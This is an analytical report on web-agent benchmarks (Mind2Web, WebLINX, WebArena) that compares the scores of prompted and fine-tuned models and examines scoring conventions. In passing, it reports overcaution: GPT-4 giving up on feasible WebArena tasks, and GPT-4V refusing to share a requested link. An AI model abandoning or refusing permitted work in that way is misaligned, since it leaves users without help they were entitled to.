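GPT-3.5 chose the right element only about 20% of the time. One likely reason is that it picked "None" too often, on the grounds that the task couldn't be finished on the current page. Most tasks do take several pages, but the model only had to choose which element to use next.

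The prompt may have encouraged the mistake. It included an instruction to choose "None" if the correct action was not in the page shown, and one of its three exemplars had "None" as the answer. A fine-tuned model can learn when to reject all the options from thousands of groups with and without the right element, but GPT-3.5 had only one sentence and three examples. GPT-4 often gave up on feasible WebArena tasks for a similar reason, and changing the prompt recovered some of the lost points.

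### Choosing the element and choosing the operation

GPT-4 found the right element more often than its step success suggests. The table below gives separate scores for choosing the element and predicting the operation. Operation F1 gives partial credit based on how closely the predicted operation, including any typed text, matches the recorded one.

| Measure | Model | New tasks | New websites | New domains |
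|---|---|---|---|---|
| Element accuracy | Flan-T5-XL | 55.1% | 42.0% | 42.1% |
| Element accuracy | GPT-4 | 41.6% | 35.8% | 37.1% |
| Operation F1 | Flan-T5-XL | 75.7% | 65.2% | 66.5% |
| Operation F1 | GPT-4 | 60.6% | 51.1% | 46.5% |

On new websites and new domains, GPT-4 was 5 or 6 points behind the fine-tuned model in choosing the element, but 14 and 20 points behind, respectively, in predicting the operation.

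Dividing step success by element accuracy gives a rough estimate of how often a model got the operation right once it had the right element. For Flan-T5-XL this was about 93% or 94% on every split. For GPT-4 it was 87% on new tasks, 84% on new websites and 71% on new domains. If GPT-4 had matched Flan-T5-XL's rate, its step success would have been about 39% on new tasks, 33% on new websites and 35% on new domains. It would then have equaled Flan-T5-XL's scores on the same 50 tasks for new websites and new domains, but would still have trailed by about 9 points on new tasks.

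This calculation is only approximate because it mixes results from the full test set and the 50-task samples, but it suggests that GPT-4's whole disadvantage on unfamiliar websites could have come from getting the operation wrong. To get the operation right, a model must follow the dataset's conventions, such as labelling a press of Enter as a click. The three examples given to GPT-4 had a selection, a click and a "None" as their answers, but no typing, so some of the gap probably reflects missing information about the format. On familiar websites, fine-tuning also gave a real advantage in finding the element.

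### The same comparison on live websites

Zheng and colleagues built the SeeAct agent around GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. Screenshots are much more compact than HTML. One truck-rental page in their paper would take 186,490 tokens as HTML but 1,445 as an image.

GPT-4V first examines the screenshot and describes the next action in words, such as clicking the "Find Your Truck" button. It then grounds the description by identifying the page element to act on. In the main version of SeeAct, it chooses this element from candidates supplied by MindAct's ranker. The prompts contain detailed instructions but no examples, so GPT-4V works zero-shot, although the ranker was trained on Mind2Web.

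The researchers then tested SeeAct and two MindAct agents on live websites, using 90 Mind2Web tasks. They updated dates where necessary and replaced tasks that no longer worked. A person watched every step, prevented logins and final submissions, and judged whether the agent had completed the task. For comparison, the researchers scored the systems on recordings, first allowing no wrong steps and then allowing one.

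| System | Recordings, no errors | Recordings, one error allowed | Live websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL, fine-tuned | 4.4% | 24.4% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4, text only | 1.1% | 12.2% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4V, choosing from a list | 3.3% | 12.2% | 37.8% |
| GPT-4V, with a person doing the grounding | 13.3% | 27.8% | 51.1% |

On the recordings, Flan-T5-XL beat both GPT-4 and GPT-4V with list grounding. On live websites, it came last.

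The evidence of an advantage over Flan-T5-XL is much stronger for GPT-4V than for text-only GPT-4. Flan-T5-XL completed 8 of the 90 tasks and GPT-4 completed 12, a difference that could well be due to chance. GPT-4V completed 34, a lead far too large to attribute to chance.

### Why the order changed

Most tasks can be completed in several ways, but a recording contains only one. A user booking a flight can enter the destination or the date first, and a user buying shoes can filter by colour or size first. Either order works on a live website, but the scoring counts only the recorded order as correct.

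Röder, Juneja and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Pipeline Failures through Fine-Grained Analysis of Web Agents*, estimated how common this is. They ran a modified SeeAct on 90 Mind2Web tasks with six models, and classified by hand the errors that Gemini 1.5 Pro made on new websites:

| Type of error | Share |
|---|---|
| Reasonable action that differs from the recording | 39.2% |
| Filters used differently or in another order | 11.4% |
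| Faulty reasoning | 21.5% |
| Confusing similar elements | 20.3% |
| Suspected mistake in the dataset | 7.6% |

About half of the actions counted as errors were acceptable. In one case, the task was to buy Nike shoes, and the model opened the Nike brand page while the annotator had gone to the "Shoes" category.

Röder and colleagues also changed the scoring to accept an element that the recording uses at another step of the same task, if the order of the steps doesn't matter. This raised scores by up to 8.3%. The correction is partial because it still counts entirely different routes as wrong, such as using the search bar instead of the filters.

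Strict scoring probably penalizes GPT-4V more than Flan-T5-XL. Flan-T5-XL was trained to imitate Mind2Web's annotators, so it is more likely to make the same choices they did than GPT-4V, which had no recordings to imitate. Röder and colleagues examined only a prompted model's errors, so their figures can't confirm this difference directly. The live results are consistent with it, since GPT-4V completed 3 tasks on the recordings and 34 on live websites, while Flan-T5-XL completed 4 and 8.

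Recovery from mistakes probably matters as well. On the recordings, Flan-T5-XL got through 22 of the 90 tasks with at most one wrong step, but it completed only 8 live. On a live website, unlike in the recorded test, the agent has to continue from wherever its mistake has led, and Flan-T5-XL had been trained only on clean demonstrations. GPT-4V could sometimes recover. In one case, it proposed correcting a phone number it had entered in the wrong format.

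The live test also gave SeeAct some advantages that had nothing to do with the size of its model:

- SeeAct could press Enter and end the task. The MindAct agents could only click, type and select, as in the recordings, so they may have been stuck wherever a search box needed Enter.
- SeeAct could see the page, while Flan-T5-XL and text-only GPT-4 read fragments of HTML.
- SeeAct's prompt led GPT-4V through an analysis of the page and its earlier actions before it chose the next one. MindAct asked for an answer straight away.

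Pop-ups could have been another advantage, because SeeAct could recognise and close them, but the testers closed them by hand.

Text-only GPT-4 and Flan-T5-XL both ran in MindAct, so comparing them comes closest to isolating the effect of the model. Their results differed by only four tasks. The gap between GPT-4V and Flan-T5-XL was much larger, which shows that a prompted agent of early 2024 could be far better on unfamiliar live websites than the best-known fine-tuned one. But that comparison is between two complete systems, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from the model and how much from the harness.

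### What human grounding isolates

In the last row of the live table, a person read GPT-4V's description of each action and carried it out. Zheng and colleagues call this oracle grounding. It removes nearly all grounding errors, so the remaining failures occur mostly because the model chose the wrong action or described it too vaguely.

With this help, GPT-4V completed 46 of the 90 tasks instead of 34. Grounding problems therefore caused roughly 12 failures, and most of the other 44 must have come from planning. The gap between human and list grounding widened on longer tasks, because they had more chances for a grounding error to make the attempt fail.

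The researchers also tried two other grounding methods on 30 recorded tasks per split. These are the step success rates:

| Grounding method | New tasks | New websites | New domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software searches for the text and type the model described | 16.1% | 12.1% | 19.0% |
| The model reads a number drawn beside the element | 20.3% | 13.9% | 23.7% |
| The model chooses from a list | 39.1% | 32.7% | 42.0% |
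| A person carries out the description | 61.9% | 65.0% | 62.1% |

GPT-4V scored from 12% to 65% on new websites, depending on how the harness turned its descriptions into actions. Labeling elements with numbers on the screenshot worked badly because GPT-4V often misread the labels. In a sample of 100 such failures, it invented a label for an unmarked element in 54 and picked the wrong element's label in 46.

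Human grounding also avoids two other sources of error. The person isn't limited to the ranker's 50 candidates, and doesn't have to choose between conflicting actions as SeeAct may, since it processes the candidates in batches and can get a plausible action from several of them.

Röder and colleagues measured this last problem separately. In their version of SeeAct, GPT-4o grounded its action correctly at 62.9% of steps when they looked only at the part of the page with the right element. Accuracy fell to 48.8% when the harness took the first usable answer from any part. Asking the model to compare the answers instead raised accuracy to 54.3% for GPT-4o, and from 24.1% to 36.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some of the apparent weakness in grounding therefore comes from the harness's poor rule for choosing between answers.

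The 51.1% is useful for studying GPT-4V, but 37.8% is the right figure for comparing complete agents, because the 51.1% depended on a person carrying out GPT-4V's plans. The introduction to the SeeAct paper compares the 51.1% with 13.3% for GPT-4 and 8.9% for Flan-T5-XL, which had no human help. In MindAct, those two models pick an element directly and don't describe a plan that a person could carry out.

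### What each kind of test is good for

The recorded test gives every model the same pages and covers more than 1,300 tasks at little cost. Unlike a live success rate, it can separate errors in choosing the element from errors in choosing the operation. It works well for measuring how often a model picks the same next action as a person, and for comparing versions of one model. But it can't show whether an agent would notice its own mistakes or reach the goal another way, and it probably favours models trained on the same annotators' recordings.

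The live test comes closer to measuring what users care about, which is whether the agent finishes the job. But it has only 90 tasks, so the two GPT-4V scores each have a margin of error of about 10 points either way. The judges had also watched the attempts, so they presumably knew which agent they were scoring. Nobody can now rerun the original test, because nearly half of the Mind2Web tasks that Xue and colleagues checked in 2025 were invalid or out of date.

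### Training on other websites

Flan-T5-XL did best on websites it had trained on, which leaves open whether a small model could do well without any Mind2Web training. In *ScribeAgent*, Shen, Jain and colleagues (2024) trained models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on 6 billion tokens of recordings from people at work, across more than 250 web domains. The larger model is slightly above the usual size limit for a small model.

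With MindAct's ranker, their step success rates compare as follows:

| Model | New tasks | New websites | New domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScribeAgent, 7 billion | 39.7% | 41.6% | 41.4% |
| ScribeAgent, 32 billion | 51.2% | 51.3% | 51.2% |
| HTML-T5-XL, trained on Mind2Web | 57.8% | 42.9% | 48.3% |
| GPT-4 with AWM | 45.1% | 33.7% | 32.6% |

ScribeAgent scores almost the same on all three splits because the websites in Mind2Web are all equally unfamiliar to it. HTML-T5-XL leads on new tasks, which use websites it trained on, but the larger ScribeAgent model leads by 8 points on new websites. Broad training can therefore help a model on pages unlike those in the benchmark's training set.

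AWM is a prompting method that gives GPT-4 routines drawn from the Mind2Web training set. GPT-4 scored 4 to 9 points higher with AWM than with MindAct, although the two results cover different numbers of tasks. Shen and colleagues list the original GPT-4 result as "zero-shot", even though the prompt included three examples.

ScribeAgent completed almost no whole tasks. The larger model got half its steps right but finished 0% of the new tasks, 2.3% of those on new websites and 0% of those in new domains. One reason is that it had learned to click on a text box before typing, whereas in Mind2Web the correct action is to type straight away. The extra click is harmless on a real website, but under the strict scoring it fails any task that involves typing.

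### Results from 2025 and 2026

Most recent work uses Multimodal-Mind2Web, a cleaned version of Mind2Web in which Zheng and colleagues paired each page with its screenshot. Its three splits have 177, 142 and 694 tasks.

Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) give the most useful recent comparison in *BrowserForge*. They collected trajectories from about 200,000 websites, excluding those that overlapped with the benchmarks, and used them to fine-tune two small Qwen3.5 models. Larger models proposed the tasks, checked the results and rewrote the reasoning, so the training is partly distillation. The OpenAI models in the comparison described each action in words, and UGround, a separate 7-billion-parameter grounding model, found the position on the screen, a step that people had done in the SeeAct experiment.

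| System | New tasks | New websites | New domains | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with UGround | 35.7% | 33.9% | 39.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5 with UGround | 47.7% | 45.0% | 48.2% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, before training | 42.1% | 36.5% | 41.5% | 40.0% |
| BrowserForge-9B (Qwen3.5-9B after training) | 48.1% | 41.3% | 45.9% | 45.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, no BrowserForge training | 46.2% | 42.6% | 46.0% | 44.9% |

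GPT-5 is about 2 points ahead of BrowserForge-9B on average. They are level on new tasks, but GPT-5 leads by almost 4 points on new websites. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so the table doesn't show how the frontier models of late 2026 would do. Small models have improved a great deal even without specialised training. Flan-T5-XL was nearly useless before fine-tuning, whereas Qwen3.5-9B scored higher than GPT-4o paired with a trained grounder.

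The choice of training data also matters. Qwen3.5-4B scored 38.2% without fine-tuning, 32.7% after Tang and colleagues fine-tuned it on data from existing public collections, and 41.3% after they fine-tuned it on an equal amount of BrowserForge data. In the main comparison, the model scored 43.8% with BrowserForge data. Since the same model and data can apparently give results 2.5 points apart, the 2-point gap between GPT-5 and BrowserForge-9B is weak evidence of a real difference.

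If each system gets four tries at a step and any correct one counts, BrowserForge-9B leads GPT-5 by 56.3% to 50.3%. Qwen2.5-VL-32B reaches 56.5%, so this lead isn't clear evidence that browser training helps. An agent can benefit from a correct try only if it has a way to select it. *Bel* (2026) describes a method that chooses among a model's candidate actions without further training, and the method raised step success for every model tested.

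Scores from different studies are hard to combine. *Why Generate a Click?* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports 49.3%, 45.0% and 45.6% for an 8-billion-parameter model trained partly on Mind2Web. These scores are higher than the 40.2%, 32.4% and 36.8% for SeeAct with GPT-4V, but the 8-billion-parameter model sees a section of the page chosen to include the right element. The same paper quotes published scores of 60.4%, 54.6% and 56.6% for Aguvis-7B, a trained screenshot agent, while Tang and colleagues list it at 37.7%, 31.7% and 36.9%. Differences in the test setup or the model version evidently changed its scores by 20 to 23 points, about ten times the gap between GPT-5 and BrowserForge-9B.

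Trained models also have trouble with some operations. On new websites, Gan and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model succeeded at 45.8% of clicks, 24.2% of typing steps and 14.8% of selections from a list. They then added small networks that read the model's choice from its internal state, and used the networks' output when its confidence was high enough. The success rate barely changed for clicks, but rose to 33.3% for typing and 39.8% for selections. The size of the gain for selections is uncertain because there were only 72 such steps. Still, the model's internal state evidently contained information about the right option that was often missing from its written command.

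The comparison shifts again on live websites, this time in the small model's favour. Tang and colleagues report that BrowserForge-9B scores 38.0% on Online-Mind2Web, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5 with UGround.

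## WebLINX: browsing on instructions given in conversation

WebLINX (2024) also uses recordings from real websites, but its agent gets instructions bit by bit in a chat and has to reply as well as browse. Small fine-tuned models scored more than twice as high as zero-shot GPT-4. On unfamiliar websites, about two thirds of that lead comes from the chat replies, so the lead in operating the browser is much smaller than the overall lead.

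### The recordings

In *WEBLINX* (Lù, Kasner and Reddy, 2024), eight trained annotators worked in pairs. In each pair, an instructor made requests in a chat, and a navigator carried them out in a browser and replied. In one recording, the instructor asks the navigator to open an encyclopedia website, the navigator replies "Yes, sure" and opens it, and the instructor then asks the navigator to search for biotechnology.

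The benchmark has 2,337 of these demonstrations on 155 websites. They average 43 turns, where a turn is one chat message or one browser action. Models train on 969 demonstrations, and 100 others of the same kind form the familiar test set. Four more test sets cover less familiar situations:

- **New websites:** 211 demonstrations on other websites of a kind that appears in training.
- **New subcategories:** 223 demonstrations of kinds of website that are missing from training, such as spreadsheets and recipe tools.
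- **New places:** 290 demonstrations on websites from other countries.
- **No view of the screen:** 444 demonstrations in which the instructor can't see the browser. Here the style of instruction is new, but the websites may not be.

The "unfamiliar" scores below are averages over these four sets.

The text-reading models get about 2,000 tokens per turn for a shortened version of the page, a few earlier messages, the last five actions and a list of ten candidate elements. A small ranking model, trained on WebLINX, picks the candidates. It includes the right element 74% of the time on the familiar set but only 52% on the unfamiliar ones, which limits the scores of both prompted and fine-tuned models.

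### How a turn earns points

The goal changes during a conversation as the instructor makes new requests, so Lù and colleagues score each turn instead of whole-task success. They compare the model's action with the navigator's to give each turn a score from 0 to 1, then average the scores and multiply by 100.

A model first has to choose the right type of action. If the navigator clicked and the model typed, the turn scores zero, even if both chose the same element. When the types match, the rest of the score depends on the action:

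- **Clicking or submitting a form:** the area shared by the two elements on the screen, divided by the total area they cover. If the navigator clicked a date box of 8,000 pixels and the model clicked a 1,600-pixel calendar icon inside it, the turn scores 0.2.
- **Replying in the chat:** the similarity of the two texts, based on the short runs of characters they share.
- **Loading a web address:** the similarity of the two addresses, compared piece by piece.
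- **Typing:** the element score multiplied by the text score, so 0.8 for the box and 0.5 for the text gives 0.4.

Even people score far below 100 on this scale. Lù and colleagues had three annotators choose the next action at 134 turns, then compared the original navigator's action with the closest of the three choices. The score averaged 48.

### Scores before and after fine-tuning

| Model | Trained on WebLINX | Unfamiliar | Familiar |
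|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | No | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | No | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| GPT-4V | No | 10.4 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | No | 10.7 | 12.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Yes | 21.2 | 30.8 |
| Sheared-LLaMA (2.7 billion parameters) | Yes | 25.0 | 37.4 |
| Llama-2-13B | Yes | 25.2 | 37.0 |

The models that were not fine-tuned are strictly zero-shot. Their prompt lists the possible actions and instructs them to answer without explanation, so they cannot write out their reasoning first.

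The two rows for GPT-3.5 are the most informative because they isolate the effect of training. Lù and colleagues tested the same version of the model, with the same form of input, before and after fine-tuning it through OpenAI's service on about 24,000 turns. Its score rose by 12.7 points on the unfamiliar sets and 20.5 on the familiar one. GPT-3.5 had trailed GPT-4 Turbo before fine-tuning but scored about twice as high as GPT-4 Turbo afterward, so training affected the score far more than the difference between the two models did.

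Llama-2-13B gained even more, but it started from a score near zero. Model size made little difference after training, since Sheared-LLaMA, a cut-down version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, did as well as the 13-billion-parameter model. Both beat the fine-tuned GPT-3.5. It is unclear why, partly because OpenAI's service let users adjust very few training settings.

### Which actions account for the gap

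Overall, zero-shot models chose the same type of action as the navigator about 42% of the time, compared with about 80% for fine-tuned ones. The rates vary a great deal by type. These are for the unfamiliar sets:

| Navigator's action | GPT-3.5, zero-shot | GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | GPT-4 Turbo, zero-shot | Llama-2-13B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 73.8% | 83.7% | 60.1% | 87.6% |
| Reply | 9.1% | 93.1% | 17.3% | 99.9% |
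| Type | 31.8% | 60.8% | 67.0% | 62.1% |
| Load an address | 24.7% | 39.4% | 29.2% | 51.7% |
| Submit a form | 5.5% | 46.3% | 4.9% | 53.9% |

The scores for the same turns, which count a wrong type as zero, are:

| Part of the action | GPT-3.5, zero-shot | GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | GPT-4 Turbo, zero-shot | Llama-2-13B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Element clicked | 13.5 | 16.7 | 13.1 | 20.9 |
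| Text of reply | 1.4 | 30.5 | 4.4 | 36.2 |
| Box typed into | 19.5 | 49.5 | 43.6 | 54.9 |
| Text typed | 15.3 | 33.9 | 33.9 | 34.9 |
| Address loaded | 21.3 | 28.4 | 23.8 | 33.6 |
| Form submitted | 2.8 | 43.6 | 2.3 | 48.2 |

Among the common action types, replies show by far the largest difference. The published match rates imply that replies make up about 30% of all turns and clicks about half. On that basis, replies account for nearly 10 points of the 14.5-point gap between GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-2-13B, and for about 9 of the 12.7 points that GPT-3.5 gained from fine-tuning.

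Leaving out the replies gives a rough score for browsing alone. On the unfamiliar sets, GPT-4 Turbo would get about 14 and Llama-2-13B about 21, and fine-tuning would raise GPT-3.5 from about 12 to 18. On the familiar set, GPT-4 Turbo would get about 16 and Llama-2-13B about 34. Fine-tuning improved browsing, but the gain was much larger on the kinds of website the model had trained on.

Dividing the click score by the match rate shows how well a model chose an element when it clicked. On the unfamiliar sets, the results are nearly the same, at 21.7 for GPT-4 Turbo and 23.8 for Llama-2-13B. If GPT-4 Turbo had clicked as often as Llama-2-13B without becoming less accurate, about three quarters of the gap in click scores would have disappeared. On the familiar set, the results are 26.7 and 35.7, and clicking as often would have closed only half the gap.

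These estimates may be slightly too favorable to GPT-4 Turbo, because it may have clicked mainly when the right element was obvious. But they fit the Mind2Web results, where GPT-4's deficit on unfamiliar websites also seemed to come largely from getting the operation wrong.

GPT-4 Turbo had a different weakness in typing, where it was worse than Llama-2-13B at choosing the text box. It typed on 67% of the turns where the navigator did, slightly more often than Llama-2-13B. When the models typed on those turns, GPT-4 Turbo's element score averaged about 65 and Llama-2-13B's about 88.

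Loading an address is the only action where a zero-shot model was competitive, with GPT-4 Turbo scoring 23.8 and fine-tuned Sheared-LLaMA 20.5. The addresses GPT-4 Turbo loaded were usually closer to the navigator's than Llama-2-13B's were, probably because a large general model is trained on more web addresses.

### Habits and mistakes

The results for replies strongly support the objection that the fine-tuned models won by learning the annotators' habits. Even a Flan-T5 model with 250 million parameters replied at every turn where the navigator did, and clicked at 99.8% of the turns where the navigator clicked. It almost never typed, loaded a page or submitted a form, so it can't have understood the tasks very well. Something in the input must mark the reply turns clearly enough for a tiny model to recognize them.

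GPT-4 had no way to learn when the navigator would reply before acting. When an instructor asks for a website, opening it immediately is sensible, but that action scores zero if the navigator said "Yes, sure" first. On the validation and familiar sets, GPT-4V produced 220 replies and Llama-2-13B produced 1,194.

Wording also affects the score. When an instructor asked to like and bookmark a listing, the navigator and Llama-2-13B both answered "Alright". GPT-4V answered, "Understood. If you need further assistance, just let me know." This answer is polite but shares almost no text with the navigator's recorded one. The example exaggerates the difference in length, since the two models' replies averaged about 60 characters each. In another case, an instructor wanted an email offering a discount. The navigator asked who should receive it, while GPT-4V asked about the details of the discount,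 which is just as reasonable.

Browser actions also follow conventions. In the encyclopedia recording, the navigator clicked the search box before typing. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4V typed "biotechnology" directly into the correct box and scored zero, while the fine-tuned Llama models clicked the box, as the navigator had. ScribeAgent lost points on Mind2Web for doing the opposite, clicking before typing.

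But GPT-4V also made mistakes that no choice of convention would excuse:

- It opened a news item from 3:30 a.m. when the instructor had asked for the one from 4:15.
- It tried to close and reopen a delivery window that was already open at the right place.
- It put a recipient's name in the subject line of an email.
- It typed an email address into a password box.
- It gave the wrong link when asked to share one, and in another case refused to share a link at all.

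Llama-2-13B got all of these right. But when asked for the top questions of the week, it clicked on a heading that did nothing, while GPT-4V correctly chose the "Week" button. Both models left out the title when writing a post. Lù and colleagues picked these cases to illustrate the models' behaviour, so the cases don't show how common each kind of mistake is.

The 134 turns with extra human answers provide a better test because a model gets credit for matching any of four people, which should reduce the penalty for not sharing one navigator's habits. On these turns, GPT-4 Turbo scored 16.9, or 54% of the fine-tuned Llama-2-13B's 31.5. On the full validation set, with only the original navigator's answer to match, it reached 36% of Llama-2-13B's score. The extra answers seem to have helped GPT-4 Turbo more than Llama-2-13B, though the smaller sample may also differ from the full set in other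 ways.

Even so, a large gap remained. GPT-4 Turbo chose the same type of action, such as clicking, typing or replying, as at least one person at 58% of these turns, while the human annotators averaged 93% agreement with one another. The annotators' agreement would be less meaningful if all three had also worked on the recordings and picked up the same habits.

In the same sample, GPT-4 Turbo scored 21 on the choice of element, the fine-tuned Llama-2-13B scored 28, and the annotators scored between 56 and 59. The fine-tuned model led GPT-4 Turbo by 7 points, but both models trailed the annotators by at least 28.

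If missing information about conventions caused most of the gap, a better prompt should help. Lù and colleagues tried adding a description and an example of each action. GPT-4V's score on the familiar set barely changed, from 13.5 to 13.0, and GPT-3.5's fell from 10.9 to 8.5. These results are limited evidence against the objection because the prompt still left out some conventions. Its one example of a reply was a request for more details, and it had no instruction to acknowledge a request before acting on it. The examples were heavily shortened to save space. A prompt that spelled out the annotators' habits might have done much better, but Lù and colleagues didn't test one.

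### The drop on unfamiliar websites

Fine-tuned models lost much more than prompted ones when they moved away from familiar material. Here are the scores on three of the test sets:

| Model | Familiar | New websites | New subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, zero-shot | 12.2 | 11.8 | 9.5 |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 30.8 | 23.2 | 20.2 |
| Sheared-LLaMA, fine-tuned | 37.4 | 26.8 | 25.1 |
| Llama-2-13B, fine-tuned | 37.0 | 27.0 | 24.3 |

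Llama-2-13B lost 10 points on new websites, while GPT-4 Turbo lost less than half a point. The new websites therefore can't have been much harder in themselves, so most of Llama-2-13B's drop must come from unfamiliarity. Part of the drop probably comes from the ranking model, which was also trained on WebLINX and found the right element 53% of the time on new websites, compared with 74% on familiar ones.

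Llama-2-13B scored another 2.7 points lower on new subcategories. Lù and colleagues conclude that models struggle to transfer skills between kinds of task, such as from booking a restaurant to booking a medical appointment. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because GPT-4 Turbo's score also fell, by 2.3 points, between the same two test sets, and it hadn't trained on either kind of website. The tasks in the new subcategories may themselves be harder, or harder to score.

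### Newer models

Lù's research group, McGill NLP, later fine-tuned a newer model, Llama 3 8B, on the same training turns. The resulting model, *Llama-3-8B-Web*, scored 28.8 on the unfamiliar sets, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4V. Its click score was 27.1, compared with 20.9 for Llama-2-13B, but its reply score was only slightly higher, at 37.5 against 36.2. The better starting model therefore seems to have helped mainly with browsing, as we'd expect if the older models had already learned most of what there was to learn about replies.

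In March 2026, this model still led McGill NLP's *Leaderboard*, where the newest zero-shot results were for GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4V. The large lead of fine-tuned models on the original benchmark is therefore over general models from 2023.

Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues tested somewhat newer models in December 2024, using a revised version called WebLINX 1.1. Lù and colleagues ask researchers to report its results separately, because it scores a substantially different set of steps and includes actions on browser tabs. The zero-shot scores were:

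| Model | WebLINX 1.1 |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.5 |
| o1 Mini | 12.5 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 11.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.9 |

These models could reason in writing before they acted, yet their scores are in the same low range as GPT-4's on the original version. The differences between them are also small. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is only 2 points ahead of GPT-4o Mini here, but it completed about twice as many tasks on WebArena (36.2% against 17.4%). The larger Llama model did worse than the smaller one on WebLINX 1.1 but clearly better on WebArena. The ability to finish tasks in a working browser appears to have little effect on a model's zero-shot WebLINX score, probably because the score depends so much on matching what a particular navigator did.

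## WebArena and WorkArena: working copies of web applications

A model's WebLINX score depends heavily on whether it makes the same choices as one recorded navigator. WebArena and WorkArena avoid this problem by letting the agent take any route through real software and checking the result.

Fine-tuned small models have beaten GPT-4o in these tests too, so training can do more than teach a model the annotators' habits. But most of these models were trained on the same websites used to test them, and the best general models of 2026 perform much better than they do.

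### The websites and the scoring

WebArena's main sites are an online shop, the shop's administration pages, a discussion forum, a GitLab site for sharing code, and a map. Testers reset them before an evaluation so that every agent starts from the same data.

Some tasks require an answer, such as which three products sold best in January 2023. Others require a change to the site, such as adding two people to a GitLab project, and the scoring program checks the site's data or the final page for that change.

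In Zhou and colleagues' original 2023 test, the best GPT-4 agent completed 14.4% of the 812 tasks, compared with 78% for people. Later studies often use only some of the tasks. WebArena-Lite consists of 165 tasks that people have checked for errors, and the BrowserGym framework reserves 381 for testing. Scores on different sets are only roughly comparable.

WorkArena, the set of office tasks on ServiceNow, has several levels of difficulty. The 330 tasks in level 1 (L1) each involve one kind of operation, such as ordering equipment, filling in a form, sorting a list or reading a chart. Level 2 (L2) combines operations into tasks of up to 50 steps. In one of these, the agent has to find the list of company hardware, filter it by user and report when a warranty expires.

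### WebRL: practice on the test websites

*WebRL* (Qi, Liu et al., 2024) trained Llama 3.1 8B to use the WebArena sites. Before training, the model completed 4.8% of WebArena-Lite tasks, and GPT-4 Turbo completed 17.6%. Imitating human demonstrations of about 1,000 tasks raised Llama's score to 20.6%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 42.4%.

The reinforcement learning repeats four steps:

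1. The agent attempts a batch of tasks on the websites.
2. A judge model reads the instruction, the agent's actions and the final page, and decides whether the attempt succeeded. Qi and colleagues trained it on attempts that the benchmark's own scoring rules had already marked.
3. The agent's parameters change to make helpful actions more likely.
4. A language model writes new tasks that resemble the ones the agent failed. A second model, the critic, estimates the agent's chance of success on each. The system keeps tasks with estimates between 5% and 75%, and the researchers remove any that are clearly impossible.

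In step 3, the system has to decide which actions helped, although it learns only whether the whole attempt succeeded. It uses the critic's estimate of the chance of success before and after each action. The credit for an action, called its advantage, is:

```
A = ½ × (estimate after − estimate before)
  + ½ × (final result − estimate before)
```

The final result is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Suppose an action raises the estimate from 0.4 to 0.6 and the attempt later succeeds. Its advantage is ½ × (0.6 − 0.4) + ½ × (1 − 0.4), or 0.4. If the attempt fails instead, the advantage is −0.1, so a sensible action in a failed attempt loses only a little credit.

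The training then aims for this change in the action's probability:

```
new probability / old probability = e^(A/β)
```

If β is 1, an advantage of 0.4 makes the action about 1.5 times as likely, and an advantage of −0.1 makes it about 10% less likely. A larger β keeps the model closer to its previous version, so it is less likely to lose earlier skills while learning new ones. The system also trains on actions from past successes, choosing those to which the model assigns a fairly high probability, but not one close to 1.

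The results on WebArena-Lite vary a great deal by site:

| Model | Forum | GitLab | Shop admin | Map | Shop | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 10.5% | 16.7% | 14.3% | 36.7% | 13.3% | 17.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 0.0% | 3.3% | 2.9% | 3.3% | 11.1% | 4.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation only | 36.8% | 6.7% | 20.0% | 33.3% | 17.8% | 20.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, WebRL | 63.2% | 46.7% | 54.3% | 36.7% | 31.1% | 42.4% |

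The trained model completed 70 of the 165 tasks and GPT-4 Turbo completed 29, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The trained model led by 53 percentage points on the forum and 40 on the shop's administration pages, but the two models tied on the map.

Imitation produced nearly all the gain on the map and more than half the gain on the forum. On GitLab, it added only 3 points, while reinforcement learning added another 40. Qi and colleagues found that the imitation-trained models often got stuck repeating an action, such as scrolling down a table. The WebRL model did this less and was better at changing its approach. When a map search for a pharmacy "within a 20-minute walking distance" found nothing useful, it searched for nearby pharmacies without the time limit.

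Generating new tasks probably helped. DigiRL, an earlier reinforcement-learning method that uses a fixed set of tasks, reached 30.3% with the same starting model. The two methods also update the model differently, so the 12-point difference doesn't isolate the effect of the new tasks.

Model size mattered less than training. After training with WebRL, the 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 49.1% in the preprint of *WebRL* and 47.3% in the published version, only 5 to 7 points above the 8-billion-parameter model.

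### How the prompt changes GPT-4o's score

GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o had only a simple prompt in the WebRL comparison, where GPT-4o scored 13.9%. Other studies got much more out of GPT-4o:

| Setup for GPT-4o | Tasks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt, WebRL study | 165 | 13.9% |
| BrowserGym, 2024 runs | 381 | 31.5% |
| ScribeAgent's harness, with GPT-4o in every role | 812 | 34.2% |
| WebPilot, which explores several possible action sequences | 812 | 37.2% |
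| BrowserGym, Go-Browse study | 812 | 37.6% |

The 8-billion-parameter WebRL model leads GPT-4o by 28 points if we use GPT-4o's lowest score and by 5 if we use its highest. The 5-point lead is the better estimate of what training added beyond good prompting, though it's rough because the task sets differ. Two of GPT-4o's scores differ by 6 points even though both come from BrowserGym.

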